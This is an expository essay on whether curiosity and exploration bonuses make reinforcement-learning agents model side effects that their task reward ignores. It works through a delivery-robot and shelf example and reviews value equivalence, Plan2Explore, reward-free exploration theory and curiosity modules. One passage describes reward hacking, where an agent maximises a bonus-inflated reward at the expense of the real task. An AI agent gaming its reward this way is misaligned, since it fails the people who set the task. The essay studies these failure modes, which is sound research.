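# Do curiosity and exploration bonuses make agents model side effects their reward ignores?

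## How a task reward can leave side effects out of an agent's model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and the next state. Engineers design this task reward, or extrinsic reward, to represent a job they want done, such as scoring points in a game or delivering parcels. Many agents also compute a second reward for themselves when they reach something new, surprising or informative. Researchers call this an exploration bonus, an intrinsic reward or curiosity. They add it because an agent that rarely receives a task reward may otherwise stop exploring too soon.

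A task reward covers very little of what an agent does to its surroundings. A side effect is any change the agent causes that neither increases nor decreases its task reward. Many side effects are trivial, but others would upset people a good deal, and the task reward doesn't distinguish between them. An agent can deliberately avoid a bad side effect only if it can predict it, so it matters whether the agent's model of its environment includes side effects. Exploration bonuses might help, since an agent can earn them for learning things that are irrelevant to its task. They might also cause problems, because an agent usually learns what an action does by trying it, which can cause the side effect.

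### A robot, a shelf and two routes

A hypothetical delivery robot earns a task reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers and nothing for anything else. A shelf near its path topples when touched. The fallen shelf never blocks a route or damages a parcel, so it doesn't affect any delivery, now or later. Someone has to stand it up again between trips and would much rather the robot left it alone. The toppling is therefore a harmful side effect, but the reward contains no term for it.

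The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards each would bring, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor fixes how much less; here it is 0.9 per step. The value of a state under a policy, as Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards. A delivery four steps away is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.9⁴, which is 0.656. A delivery six steps away is worth 0.9⁶, which is 0.531. (Some authors leave the first step undiscounted. That multiplies both figures by the same amount and leaves their order alone.)

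In layout 1, the shelf stands on the four-step route, where the robot hits it at step 2, and the route around it takes six steps. A robot that maximises task reward will knock the shelf over on every trip, because doing so earns it 0.125 more than going around. In layout 2, the four-step route is clear, and a route that touches the shelf, again at step 2, takes six steps. Here the same robot leaves the shelf alone, but only because the clear route is shorter.

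### Models that only have to get the value right

Some agents learn only which actions earn reward. Others learn a world model, which predicts what follows from an action, and plan by comparing the futures it predicts. The obvious way to train a world model is on recorded steps, penalising every error in its prediction of the next observation. After enough collisions in its training data, such a model would predict that a collision will knock over a shelf. But a model has limited capacity and environments are very detailed, so Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model should capture only what planning uses.

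The definition of value equivalence uses the Bellman update, a basic step in planning. The update takes any function that assigns each state a number. Under a given policy, it replaces each state's number with the expected immediate reward plus the discount factor times the expected number of the next state. Repeating this update long enough gives the policy's true value. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. A model can therefore be value equivalent to the environment without resembling it in any other respect.

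The robot's values in layout 1 show how a model can leave out the shelf without changing the robot's plan. After the collision at step 2, two steps remain, so the state "shelf toppled, two steps to go" has value 0.9², or 0.81. The state "shelf standing, two steps to go" would also have value 0.81, because the same delivery lies ahead. Working backwards, the state before the collision has value 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and the starting state has value 0.656. If the model merges the two states into one, "two steps to go", it no longer represents the shelf, but all these values stay the same. The planner still compares 0.656 with 0.531, picks the short route, and is right about deliveries.

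*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proves a general form of this. Suppose the state splits into two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy under consideration depends only on x. Then a model can get all those values right with any dynamics for y. For the robot, x is its position and y is the shelf. A model could predict that the shelf never falls, or that it falls and then rises by itself at step 3, and still get the values right.

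A model can leave out the shelf because nothing the planner has to compute depends on it, but it doesn't have to. A perfect model of the environment is also value equivalent, and a learner with spare capacity may happen to represent the shelf. The result also depends on which policies and functions the designer considers. If the designer adds a function that scores a standing shelf 1 and a toppled shelf 0, the merged model fails because it cannot reproduce the update. It also fails if the designer adds a policy that halts the robot whenever the shelf is on the floor. That policy's true value in layout 1 is zero, but a model in which the shelf stays up would put it at 0.656. Grimm and colleagues showed in the 2020 paper that as the sets grow to include all policies and all functions, only the perfect model remains value equivalent.

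*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind and the best-known working system that uses this principle. MuZero turns an observation into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning, and updates that state one imagined action at a time. At each imagined step the model outputs a reward, a value and a policy, and training penalises errors in these three, along with large network weights. Training does not require the hidden state to reproduce the observation or match the true state of the world. In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero reached the level of AlphaZero, a predecessor that was given the rules, so leaving the rest of the world out of its training targets did little harm to its play.

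*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) traces close relatives of MuZero's training method through later work on continuous control, and the textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes such a model as one that keeps what control needs and may be poor at reconstructing pixels. Voelcker and colleagues also found that when the model makes random forecasts, the usual training method penalises the spread of predicted values across the model's own samples as well as the error in predicted value. This pushes the model towards less randomness than the environment has, so they propose subtracting the spread. The correction would not make the model represent the shelf, because the training still depends only on differences in value, and a standing shelf and a toppled one have the same value.

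### Paying an agent to explore

An exploration bonus enters as a second term in the reward:

total reward = task reward + weight × bonus

The weight sets how much novelty counts relative to deliveries. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula with a weight that can shrink during training, and warns that a persistent bonus may pull the final policy away from the best one for the task. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) call it reward hacking when the agent settles on behaviour that maximises the combined reward at the expense of the real reward.

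Four kinds of bonus matter most here. A visit-count bonus shrinks as the agent meets the same observation again. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a version equal to one over the square root of the count, so a count of 100 gives a tenth of the bonus that a count of 1 gives. In prediction-error curiosity, the bonus is the error in the agent's forecast of the next observation, or of features extracted from it. In random network distillation, it is the error a trained network makes in copying the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network on the current observation, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations. In ensemble disagreement, which *CIG* (2026) describes as the bonus in an agent called Plan2Explore, it is the variance among the forecasts of several models trained on the same experience.

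These methods are now also used outside robotics and games. *Count Counts* (2025), for instance, uses a count-based bonus to train language models to reason, and scales the bonus down so that it does not outweigh the reward for a correct outcome.

Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the increase in expected return that an optimal learner gets from what it has observed so far. Information that cannot raise the return has no value. If the robot is already certain that shelves never affect deliveries, an ideal explorer in its position would have no reason to learn how they fall. If it only suspects this, looking may be useful, since a fallen shelf might block the way. By contrast, a visit-count or prediction-error bonus rewards the robot for an unfamiliar sight or a wrong forecast whether or not what it learns helps with parcels. This is a defect for task performance, and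 the literature mostly treats it as one. But it is also what makes these bonuses appealing for side effects, because they can reward learning about reward-irrelevant dynamics, the parts of how the environment changes that make no difference to the task reward, which an ideal explorer would ignore.

### What more experience can settle

Bonuses for surprise or disagreement are proxies for how much the agent has yet to learn. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) sets out the standard distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the learner's ignorance. More information can in principle remove only the epistemic kind.

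A coin of unknown bias has both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose it lands heads either 80 percent or 20 percent of the time, and the two are equally likely. The first toss then has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the bias would still leave 0.72 bits, because the coin sometimes lands on its less likely side. Those 0.72 bits are aleatoric. The other 0.28 are epistemic, and they disappear as the tosses reveal which coin it is. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) makes the same point about a new coin, noting that someone who has tossed it a thousand times knows far more about its bias, but the next toss is as random as ever. When the bias could be anything, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes, the best estimates improve only with the square root of the number of tosses. The visit-count bonus falls at the same rate, which is one reason to treat it as a rough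 measure of what remains to be learned.

An agent that confuses the two kinds of uncertainty can keep collecting a bonus for pure noise, a failure known as the noisy-TV problem. The shelf raises a more basic difficulty with the word "reducible". Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already found the word unclear on closer inspection, and Young (2026) turns the worry into a proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In Young's construction, every training example comes from one place, where the outcomes are fair coin flips unrelated to a certain hidden bit. At a second place, the outcome equals the hidden bit. The learner's uncertainty about the second place is epistemic, since anyone who knew the bit would have none. Yet no amount of data from the first place reduces that uncertainty, while one observation at the second place would remove it.

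The robot in layout 2 is close to this case. It drives the clear route because the reward is there, and after ten thousand deliveries it may know no more about what happens when it touches the shelf than it did after the first, even though it could learn this from a single touch. The match is not exact, because Young's proof assumes that data from the first place carry no information about the second, while a real robot might generalise from other things it has bumped into.

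Young also doubts that ensemble disagreement measures this kind of ignorance. The preprint analyzes two training regimes. In one, the models' predictions converge while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change. In the other, the spread of their predictions reflects their random initial weights. In the first regime, the models could agree about a shelf that none of them had any data on, and the robot would then earn no bonus for going to look. Young presents the regimes as two extremes, with ordinary practice between them, so how much either problem affects a working ensemble is an empirical question.

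### Experience and the training loss

The two layouts separate the influence of the training data from that of the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. In layout 1, the robot topples the shelf on every delivery, so its records contain ample evidence of the side effect. Whether the model learns to predict the toppling depends on the training loss. In layout 2, a robot that has settled on the clear route has no collisions in its records, so the model can't learn about collisions from those records, whatever loss is used.

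An exploration bonus changes where the agent goes, and so what data it collects, but it does not by itself change the loss used to train the agent's model. A robot could therefore earn a bonus for touching the shelf, touch it fifty times, train a value-equivalent model on the results, and end up with a model that leaves out the shelf. A robot with no bonus could learn the shelf's behaviour thoroughly in layout 1 if its model has to predict observations.

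Experiments on other tasks confirm that the loss matters even when the data stay the same. Grimm and colleagues used a random policy to collect data from small test environments, including a four-room maze and a ball-catching game. They then trained one model on the data with a loss for predicting transitions and another with a value-equivalence loss. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, most clearly when model capacity was most restricted. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) added a loss for reconstructing observations to MuZero. This made the model more faithful, but the role of planning changed little. Neither study looked for side effects, but they show that the loss determines which parts of the experience a model uses its capacity to represent. When that capacity is limited, a designer has good reason to choose a value-equivalence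 loss, which can leave out side effects that the reward ignores.

If the planner's values include the exploration bonus, a value-equivalent model has to distinguish states that lead to different bonuses, because those states have different values. The model might therefore represent a toppled shelf while it is still novel, but once the bonus has faded, the loss no longer requires it to. Some methods also compute the bonus with a separate network that the planner doesn't use, so whatever that network has learned about shelves may not affect which route the agent chooses.

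### Harm foreseen and harm reached

Harm is foreseeable if the agent's own model predicts it before the agent acts, and reachable if the agent's policy can cause it or tends towards it. Harm can be one without the other. In layout 1, the toppling is reachable on every trip, but the merged model never predicts it. In layout 2, a robot whose model includes the shelf and whose only reward is for deliveries can foresee the toppling and take the clear route. In layout 1, the same robot would foresee the crash and still drive into the shelf, because the short route is worth 0.125 more.

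People who agree on these definitions can still hold three different views about what a bonus does. The hopeful view is that a bonus leads an agent to try things its task gives it no reason to try, and that by learning what happens, the agent comes to foresee side effects a task-only agent would miss. A more sceptical view is that the bonus mostly measures unfamiliarity, and that the way agents compute it, together with the loss that trains their models, leaves the side effects unmodelled. The most pessimistic view is that the bonus gives the agent a reason to touch the shelf, whatever it learns.

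## The case that exploring teaches an agent what its reward ignores

In layout 2, the robot's records contain no collisions with the shelf. On the hopeful view, an exploration bonus supplies them by giving the robot a reason to touch the shelf that has nothing to do with parcels. If the robot's world model has to predict what the camera will show next, the model learns from the collision, and on later trips the robot can predict that the shelf will topple before it acts.

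Exploring can teach an agent what its reward ignores only if the bonus takes the agent to places its task would not, and the model retains what the agent finds there. The evidence is much stronger on where agents go than on what their models retain.

### Curiosity as a way of building a model

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) defined curiosity as the desire to improve a world model. At the time, programs that learned such models mostly collected their training data by ad hoc methods, such as acting at random. Schmidhuber objected that this wastes time on situations that the model already predicts well or is unlikely to predict any better. His earlier design rewarded the program whenever its model made a wrong prediction. The program would bring about situations that the model got wrong. As the model improved, the reward would disappear, and the program would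 get "bored" and move on. Errors caused by chance never disappear, however, so the 1991 design rewarded learning progress instead. A second network estimated how reliable the model's predictions were, and the program earned a reward in proportion to the change in that estimate. It added this to any external reward, as later agents add a bonus to a task reward.

Schmidhuber tested the design in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, where some of the environment's reactions were random and others deterministic. He scored the model by summing its squared errors over all possible deterministic reactions. This error fell up to ten times faster with the curiosity reward than with random search. The score comes close to measuring whether exploring teaches an agent what its reward ignores, since it counts every predictable reaction, whether or not it is useful for a task. But a comparison with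 an agent pursuing a task, rather than with random search, would have been more relevant to side effects. A world of 100 states is also small enough for a program to search more or less exhaustively.

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) replaced the single model and its reliability estimate with disagreement among an ensemble of models. Its agent can explore without a task reward. The idea comes from active learning, in which a learner chooses its own training examples, and from experimental design in statistics, which also uses the variance across models to decide how to investigate a system.

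### How Plan2Explore works

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) combined disagreement with planning. Its agent, Plan2Explore, builds on Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model from camera images and trains its policy inside that model. Plan2Explore first explores without any task reward and receives a task only afterwards.

The world model's encoder, a neural network, compresses each 64-by-64-pixel image into a list of features. A recurrent network combines these features with the last action and a memory of earlier steps to produce a latent state, a compact summary of the situation. The model can predict the next latent state from the current one and an action, without the next image, and it can generate long imagined sequences by repeating this step. During training, a decoder also reconstructs the image from the latent state,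 and its errors add to the loss used to train the whole model. Unlike a value-equivalence loss, this loss penalises the model for giving a standing shelf and a toppled one the same latent state, as long as the two look different on camera.

Sekar and colleagues trained five small networks alongside the world model, each of which predicts the features of the next image from a latent state and an action. The five start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so their predictions tend to converge in situations the data cover well and to differ elsewhere. The exploration bonus for an action is the variance among the five predictions.

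The agent can calculate this bonus without taking the action, so its policy can train on imagined sequences and learn to seek out places where the five forecasts will disagree several steps later. Prediction-error curiosity normally works only after the agent has acted, because the error is unknown until the next observation arrives, and by then the agent has already seen whatever was new. After training in imagination, the exploration policy acts in the real environment, and the agent adds the results to its stored data. The world model and the five predictors train on the larger dataset, the policy trains again inside the updated model, and the cycle repeats.

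When exploration ends, a designer supplies a reward function. The program labels its stored experience with this function, learns to predict the reward from latent states, and trains a new policy entirely inside the world model. Sekar and colleagues call this zero-shot adaptation if the new policy gets no practice in the real environment. The hopeful view relies on this phase because the designer can choose any reward function, including one that scores a standing shelf above a toppled one.

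### From information gain to disagreement

Sekar and colleagues derived their reward, the variance of five forecasts, from expected information gain, an older idea in experimental design. In a history of his own curiosity methods, Schmidhuber (2010) dates a closely related reward to 1995. That reward is the relative entropy between a learner's beliefs before and after an observation.

Suppose an agent is unsure which model of the environment, w, is the right one. The expected information gain of an action is the average number of bits that the next observation, h, will reveal about w. If H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then for any given state and action:

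information gain = H(h) − H(h given w)

H(h) is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will observe. H(h given w) is the uncertainty due to chance, which would remain even if the agent knew the right model. For the coin of unknown bias, the expected gain from the first toss is the 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

To apply this to a neural network, Sekar and colleagues treated the five predictors as five equally likely candidates for w. Each candidate's forecast is a bell curve around its own mean, and all the curves have the same fixed width. Knowing which candidate was right would then leave the same uncertainty in every situation, so H(h given w) is a constant and has no effect on which action is best. The agent only has to maximise the entropy of the five curves pooled together. That entropy has no convenient formula, but it rises as the curves move apart, so Sekar and colleagues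 used the variance of their means instead:

bonus = sum of (each mean − average mean)² ÷ (number of predictors − 1)

The variance is a rough substitute for information gain. An observation can reveal at most log₂ 5 bits, or about 2.3, about which of five equally likely networks is right. The variance has no upper limit, so the bonus can strongly favour one of two actions that are almost equally informative. A more serious worry is that the derivation treats the five networks as a fair sample of the models that might be right, whereas by Young's argument they could agree without any data.

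### The shelf under five forecasts

Suppose the five do disagree. The robot in layout 2 has not yet touched the shelf, and its predictors put the probability that the shelf topples on contact at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The squared differences from the average of 0.5 are 0.16, 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.16. They add up to 0.40, and dividing by four gives a bonus of 0.10. On the clear route, which the robot has already driven many times, the forecasts agree and the bonus is zero. Deliveries give no reward during the exploration phase, so the clear route is worth nothing. An imagined trip to the shelf, with contact at step 2, is worth 0.9² × 0.10, or 0.081, so the robot goes to the shelf.

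After the shelf falls and the predictors have trained on the collision for a while, their forecasts might be 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. These are a quarter as spread out as before, so the bonus drops to a sixteenth of its old value, or about 0.006. Once all five forecasts reach 1, the bonus is zero and the robot gains nothing more from the shelf. By then its model predicts the toppling, although no delivery ever depended on it. On the hopeful view, exploration should go this way, with the shelf falling a few times early on and the robot able to foresee the fall from then on.

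### Tests on control tasks

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that have to balance, reach, walk or run. The agents saw only images, and each experiment used three random seeds. For comparison, Sekar and colleagues also built world models from data that a prediction-error bonus or random actions had produced. Dreamer, which received the task reward throughout, served as an upper reference point. These are the average scores on all 20 tasks and the scores on four of them, after 3.5 million steps in the environment:

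| Task | Plan2Explore | Prediction-error bonus | Random actions | Dreamer, with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |
| Cheetah run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Hopper hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Finger turn hard | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Quadruped walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |

On average, Plan2Explore reached 81 percent of Dreamer's score, although it had explored without any task reward. Random actions did better than Plan2Explore on four of the 20 tasks and the prediction-error bonus did better on eight, though with three seeds the smaller gaps mean little. Exploration helped most where an agent has to do something quite specific before anything interesting happens. For the cheetah, a simulated running body, a model built from random actions was useless for running, while Plan2Explore's model was nearly as good as Dreamer's.

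Planning ahead made a large difference. In a separate comparison on eight tasks, the agents explored for 1 million steps and then practiced the task itself for 150,000 steps. Plan2Explore averaged 644, while a version with the same disagreement bonus that could plan no more than one step beyond its stored experience averaged 259.

The most relevant experiment also used the cheetah. Dreamer learned to run forward for a reward and built its world model from that experience. Plan2Explore explored the same body with no reward. Sekar and colleagues then defined three new tasks: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. Each task's reward rises with speed in the required direction, up to 10 metres per second for running and 5 radians per second for flipping. The team trained policies for each task inside each world model, with no new data.

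Dreamer's model worked well for running forward. On the other three tasks, policies trained in it did about as badly as those trained in a model built from random actions, even for running backward, which uses the same legs on the same ground. Plan2Explore's model worked for all four tasks and beat Dreamer's on the other three. Sekar and colleagues concluded that Plan2Explore had learned a global model of its environment and Dreamer had not.

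### What the cheetah test says about side effects

Both agents used the same kind of world model, with the same image decoder, so their models were useful for different things because the agents had collected different experience. This is the result's main support for the hopeful view. Even if training penalises a model for errors anywhere in the image, the model can still be useless for behaviour slightly different from the agent's usual behaviour, because the agent has never tried it. The robot has the same problem in layout 2. Exploring without a reward fixed the problem for the cheetah, and it might also fix the robot's model of the shelf.

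It would make little difference in layout 1, where the robot has already recorded a collision for every delivery. The experiment also doesn't show how exploration affects a value-equivalent model, since neither agent had one.

The new tasks are also closer to the old one than a side effect would be. Sekar and colleagues defined backward speed as forward speed with its sign reversed, so the reward for running forward already depended on the same quantity as the reward for running backward. Dreamer lacked experience of other values of that quantity. A toppling shelf is a separate object with its own behaviour, and it may take up only a small part of the image. A model could fully capture how the cheetah's legs move without capturing anything about a box that the cheetah kicks aside.

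The control tasks score a model indirectly, by how well a policy trained in it performs. In *Receding Horizon Curiosity*, Schultheis, Belousov and colleagues (2019) scored the model's forecasts directly on three classic control problems: a car in a valley, a pendulum, and a pole hinged to a cart. They started each system in random states, applied random actions, and calculated the probability the learned model had assigned to what happened next. Their method plans the sequence of actions expected to be most informative, carries it out, retrains the model and plans again. Within 20 episodes, only this method reached the best score possible for this kind of model. Model-based active exploration (MAX), an earlier method that plans actions to find disagreement among models, came second.

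Schultheis and colleagues also tried two standard exploration bonuses, one for prediction error and one for information gain, on an agent that learns a policy without planning. The resulting models were no better than those built from random actions. They attribute this to over-commitment. Almost any action earns a bonus at the start, and the agent then has to unlearn its early habits before it can reach more distant states. Curiosity can improve a model's forecasts in states that no task singles out, but in these experiments only planned exploration did so. The three systems were also very simple, with no loose objects for the agent to disturb.

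### A guarantee for rewards chosen later

Theorists have proved a stronger version of the hopeful claim for small, fully specified environments. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that explores without seeing any rewards, then receives a reward function and has to find a good policy from its stored data alone. They proved that in an environment with S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, roughly H⁵S²A/ε² episodes of exploration are enough, leaving out logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. With high probability, the agent can then take any reward function, even one that an adversary designs, and find a policy within ε of the best one for it.

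For each combination of state and time step, their algorithm sets up an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and learns policies that collect it. It then acts on policies drawn at random from the resulting large collection, counts how often each state follows each action, and uses these frequencies as its world model. Part of the robot's practice would be reaching states in which the shelf is down.

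One step in the proof shows that, for any reward function and any policy, the value calculated from the learned model is within ε of the true value. Suppose the reward is 1 if the shelf is on the floor at the end of a trip and 0 otherwise. Because values in this setting are not discounted, a policy's value under this reward is the probability that it leaves the shelf on the floor. The robot's model therefore gets this probability right to within ε for every policy, including policies the robot has never tried. No other result discussed here comes as close to guaranteeing that harm is foreseeable. The guarantee is this strong partly because the model is a table with an entry for every state and action, so it cannot save capacity by leaving out the shelf.

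Covering everything the reward ignores takes many episodes. Jin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes. If the agent knows its reward in advance, H²SA/ε² are enough, so not knowing it adds a factor of S, the number of states. Side effects can make S very large. A robot with 50 possible positions and one shelf, standing or toppled, has 100 states. With ten shelves it has 50 × 2¹⁰, or 51,200. That is 512 times as many, which increases S² by a factor of about 262,000. A robot rewarded only for deliveries can ignore the shelves and needs only 50 states.

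The guarantee also leaves out states that are hard to reach. Jin and colleagues call a state significant if some policy reaches it with probability at least ε/(2SH²). With 100 states, trips of 10 steps and ε at 0.1, this threshold is 5 in a million. The algorithm can neglect anything rarer, because an event that rare hardly changes the value of any policy as long as no reward exceeds 1. The shelf is above the threshold because the robot can reliably reach it, but a rare disaster might not be. If its harm were a million times the value of a delivery, a one-in-a-million chance of it would matter as much as a delivery. A designer could cover such cases by choosing a smaller ε, but making ε a thousand times smaller takes about a million times as many episodes.

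Later theory relaxed some of these limits. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) covers environments too large for a table, provided that their dynamics are linear in a known set of features. During exploration, the agent's only reward is a bonus based on its own uncertainty, which in effect supports Plan2Explore's approach. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes an analysis that covers all possible reward functions at once, in which the bound on the model's error for a given state and action shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. These proofs show that enough exploration can yield the necessary data, but they assume a model that makes full use of it, and none of them applies to a deep network trained on images.

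### Later systems

Plan2Explore finishes exploring before it has a task, but many agents receive a task reward and an exploration bonus together. In one such agent, *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022), the error that trains the world model also serves as the bonus. An encoder turns each observation into features, and a recurrent network summarises the history so far. From this summary and the actions that follow, the model predicts the features of later observations, up to eight steps ahead in the main Atari tests. The targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The bonus for an observation is the sum of the errors in all earlier predictions of it. In the standard version, a bonus below the running average counts as zero, so the agent concentrates on the parts of its environment that it predicts worst.

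The policy can share the encoder and the recurrent network with the world model. That partly answers the objection that a separate bonus network might learn about shelves without the policy benefiting. The policy still does not plan with the model's forecasts and only has access to the features the model has learned.

Guo and colleagues added the bonus to the game score with a weight of 0.1, and a version trained on longer sequences exceeded human scores on all ten of the Atari games that are hardest to explore. Results were much worse when the model had to predict fixed random features instead of learned ones. On a set of eight three-dimensional tasks, a single agent with a single world model reached human level on most, while earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make significant progress. In one of these tasks, the agent has to pick up a bat, knock a ball down, put the ball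 on a sensor, and enter a chamber to get an apple. A bonus can evidently lead an agent to handle objects in useful ways long before it receives any task reward for doing so. But unlike the shelf, the bat and the ball affect the task reward, because the agent needs them to get the apple.

*InDRiVE* (2025) uses ensemble disagreement as an exploration bonus for autonomous driving and pretrains a world model without any task reward. For comparison, it also runs prediction-error curiosity and random network distillation on the same model and stored data. Training the ensemble does not update the world model, so that disagreement reflects uncertainty. The bonus can therefore influence what the world model represents only through the data the car collects.

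*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder problem for the hopeful view. It tests exploration methods in Robodesk, where a simulated robot arm can push blocks, press buttons, and open a drawer. Over 1 million steps of exploration, Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm. Random network distillation mostly moved the arm around the centre of the desk, hitting the buttons there and occasionally other objects.

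One likely reason is that an arm can move in many ways and fills much of the image, so it gives the forecasts more to disagree about than a small object does. Sancaktar and colleagues average the variance over all the dimensions that the ensemble predicts. Suppose there are 1,024 of these, a falling shelf changes ten of them, and the forecasts agree about the rest. The shelf's bonus of 0.10 then shrinks to about 0.001. The robot might still explore the shelf, but only after it had exhausted many novelties with larger bonuses.

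SENSEI, a method from Sancaktar and colleagues, adds a reward for reaching interesting states. They showed GPT-4 pairs of images from earlier exploration and had it choose the more interesting one. They used these choices to train a reward function, which the agent's world model then learned to predict. The agent heads for states with high predicted interest and, once there, gives more weight to disagreement. In Robodesk, it interacted with most objects more often than Plan2Explore or random network distillation did. The interest reward was not enough by itself in MiniHack, a dungeon game, where an agent with no disagreement bonus often carried a key to a locked chest and then hovered beside it without opening it.

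Sancaktar and colleagues also repeated the test of whether exploration produces a model that is useful for later tasks, which is the hopeful view's central claim. In MiniHack, new agents learned the tasks fastest when given the world models from SENSEI's exploration. The world models from Plan2Explore's exploration did not consistently beat starting from scratch. On this evidence, disagreement alone does not reliably produce the global model that seemed likely from the cheetah test, at least where a few particular objects matter most. GPT-4's choices direct the agent towards things that people find interesting, which would probably include a shelf falling over.

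People's interest in an event does not show whether they want it to happen. Sancaktar and colleagues mention that Plan2Explore's stretching arm could push a block off the table, which could count as solving one of the benchmark's tasks. In someone's kitchen, a fall like that might well be an accident. A model trained on the data could predict the fall equally well in both cases, but its prediction would not mark the fall as harm.

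None of the works described here tests whether a bonus improves an agent's forecasts of side effects, so anyone who expects it to must extrapolate from results on running, flipping and opening chests. A direct test would not be hard to build. Two robots would learn to deliver parcels in layout 2 with the same world model and the same training loss, but only one would receive a bonus. After training, a researcher would have both models predict what happens when the robot touches the shelf, and compare the predictions with real collisions. Repeating the comparison with a value-equivalent model would show how much of any improvement remains when the training loss doesn't require the model to represent the shelf.

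## The case that exploration bonuses leave side effects unmodelled

On the sceptical view, a bonus may send the robot to the shelf repeatedly without teaching it to predict the fall. Plan2Explore is a favourable case for the hopeful view because it has to model whole images. Some other bonuses depend on predicting only a few features of the next image, and random network distillation doesn't predict the future at all. The policy may also never receive what the bonus networks learn.

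### The intrinsic curiosity module

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) introduced the intrinsic curiosity module, a well-known form of prediction-error curiosity. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wanted a bonus that did not depend on predicting pixels, because predicting pixels can lead to the noisy-TV problem. In their example, an agent keeps watching leaves move in a breeze, although the leaves do not affect it.

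Pathak and colleagues therefore divided everything that can change an agent's observations into three groups: things the agent controls; things it cannot control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle that another agent drives; and things that it neither controls nor is affected by, such as the leaves. They argued that a good set of features should capture the first two groups and leave out the third.

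The shelf belongs with the things the agent controls, since the robot can knock it over. Any side effect belongs there too, because a side effect is by definition something the agent causes. The task reward plays no part in this division, so if the features captured what Pathak and colleagues intended, they would include the shelf whether or not any delivery depended on it.

The module learns its features by guessing actions. An encoder turns each observation into a list of 288 numbers. An inverse model receives the lists for two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. Its errors train the encoder, so the features come to hold whatever helps to identify the action. A forward model then works in the other direction. It takes the features of the present observation, together with the action, and predicts the features of the next observation. Its error is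 the bonus:

bonus = (η ÷ 2) × sum of (predicted feature − actual feature)²

Here η is a constant that sets the scale. The leaves don't help the inverse model predict the agent's actions, so the encoder isn't trained to represent them, and the agent should get no lasting bonus for watching them. To test this, Pathak and colleagues filled 40 percent of an agent's view with white noise in a navigation task in VizDoom, a 3-D game. The agent with the intrinsic curiosity module still achieved a perfect score. An agent whose bonus came from errors in predicting pixels had managed the same task without the noise but did much worse with it.

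But the inverse model may also not need information that Pathak and colleagues wanted to keep. Another driver's vehicle can run the agent over, yet its position seldom helps the model infer what the agent just did, so training does little to make the encoder represent the vehicle. The encoder can omit the shelf for the same reason, even though the robot controls it.

### What guessing the last action keeps of the shelf

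Suppose the robot is beside the shelf at step 2, where it nudges the shelf half the time and waits the other half. Neither action moves the robot. If a nudge topples the shelf at once, the images after a nudge and after a wait differ only in the shelf. An inverse model whose features include the shelf can identify the action every time. Without the shelf, it can only guess, which adds one bit per example to its loss, so training will favour features that include the shelf.

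Now suppose the shelf is slow to fall. After a nudge it looks unchanged for two steps, and by the third it is on the floor. The images just before and just after the nudge are the same as those before and after a wait, so the inverse model pays one bit whether or not its features include the shelf. By the time the shelf falls, the robot is driving down the aisle. The inverse model now has to guess a driving action, which the robot's change of position already gives away. At no point does the shelf help, so the training gives no reason to keep it. (If the nudge left a visible wobble, the features would have reason to keep the wobble, but still not the fall.)

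Even when the shelf falls immediately, the encoder needs to represent the fall only if it gives the inverse model new information about the action. In layouts 1 and 2, the robot hits the shelf by driving into it. If the robot's change of position is enough to identify the action, the encoder can leave out the shelf, even though it topples at the moment of contact.

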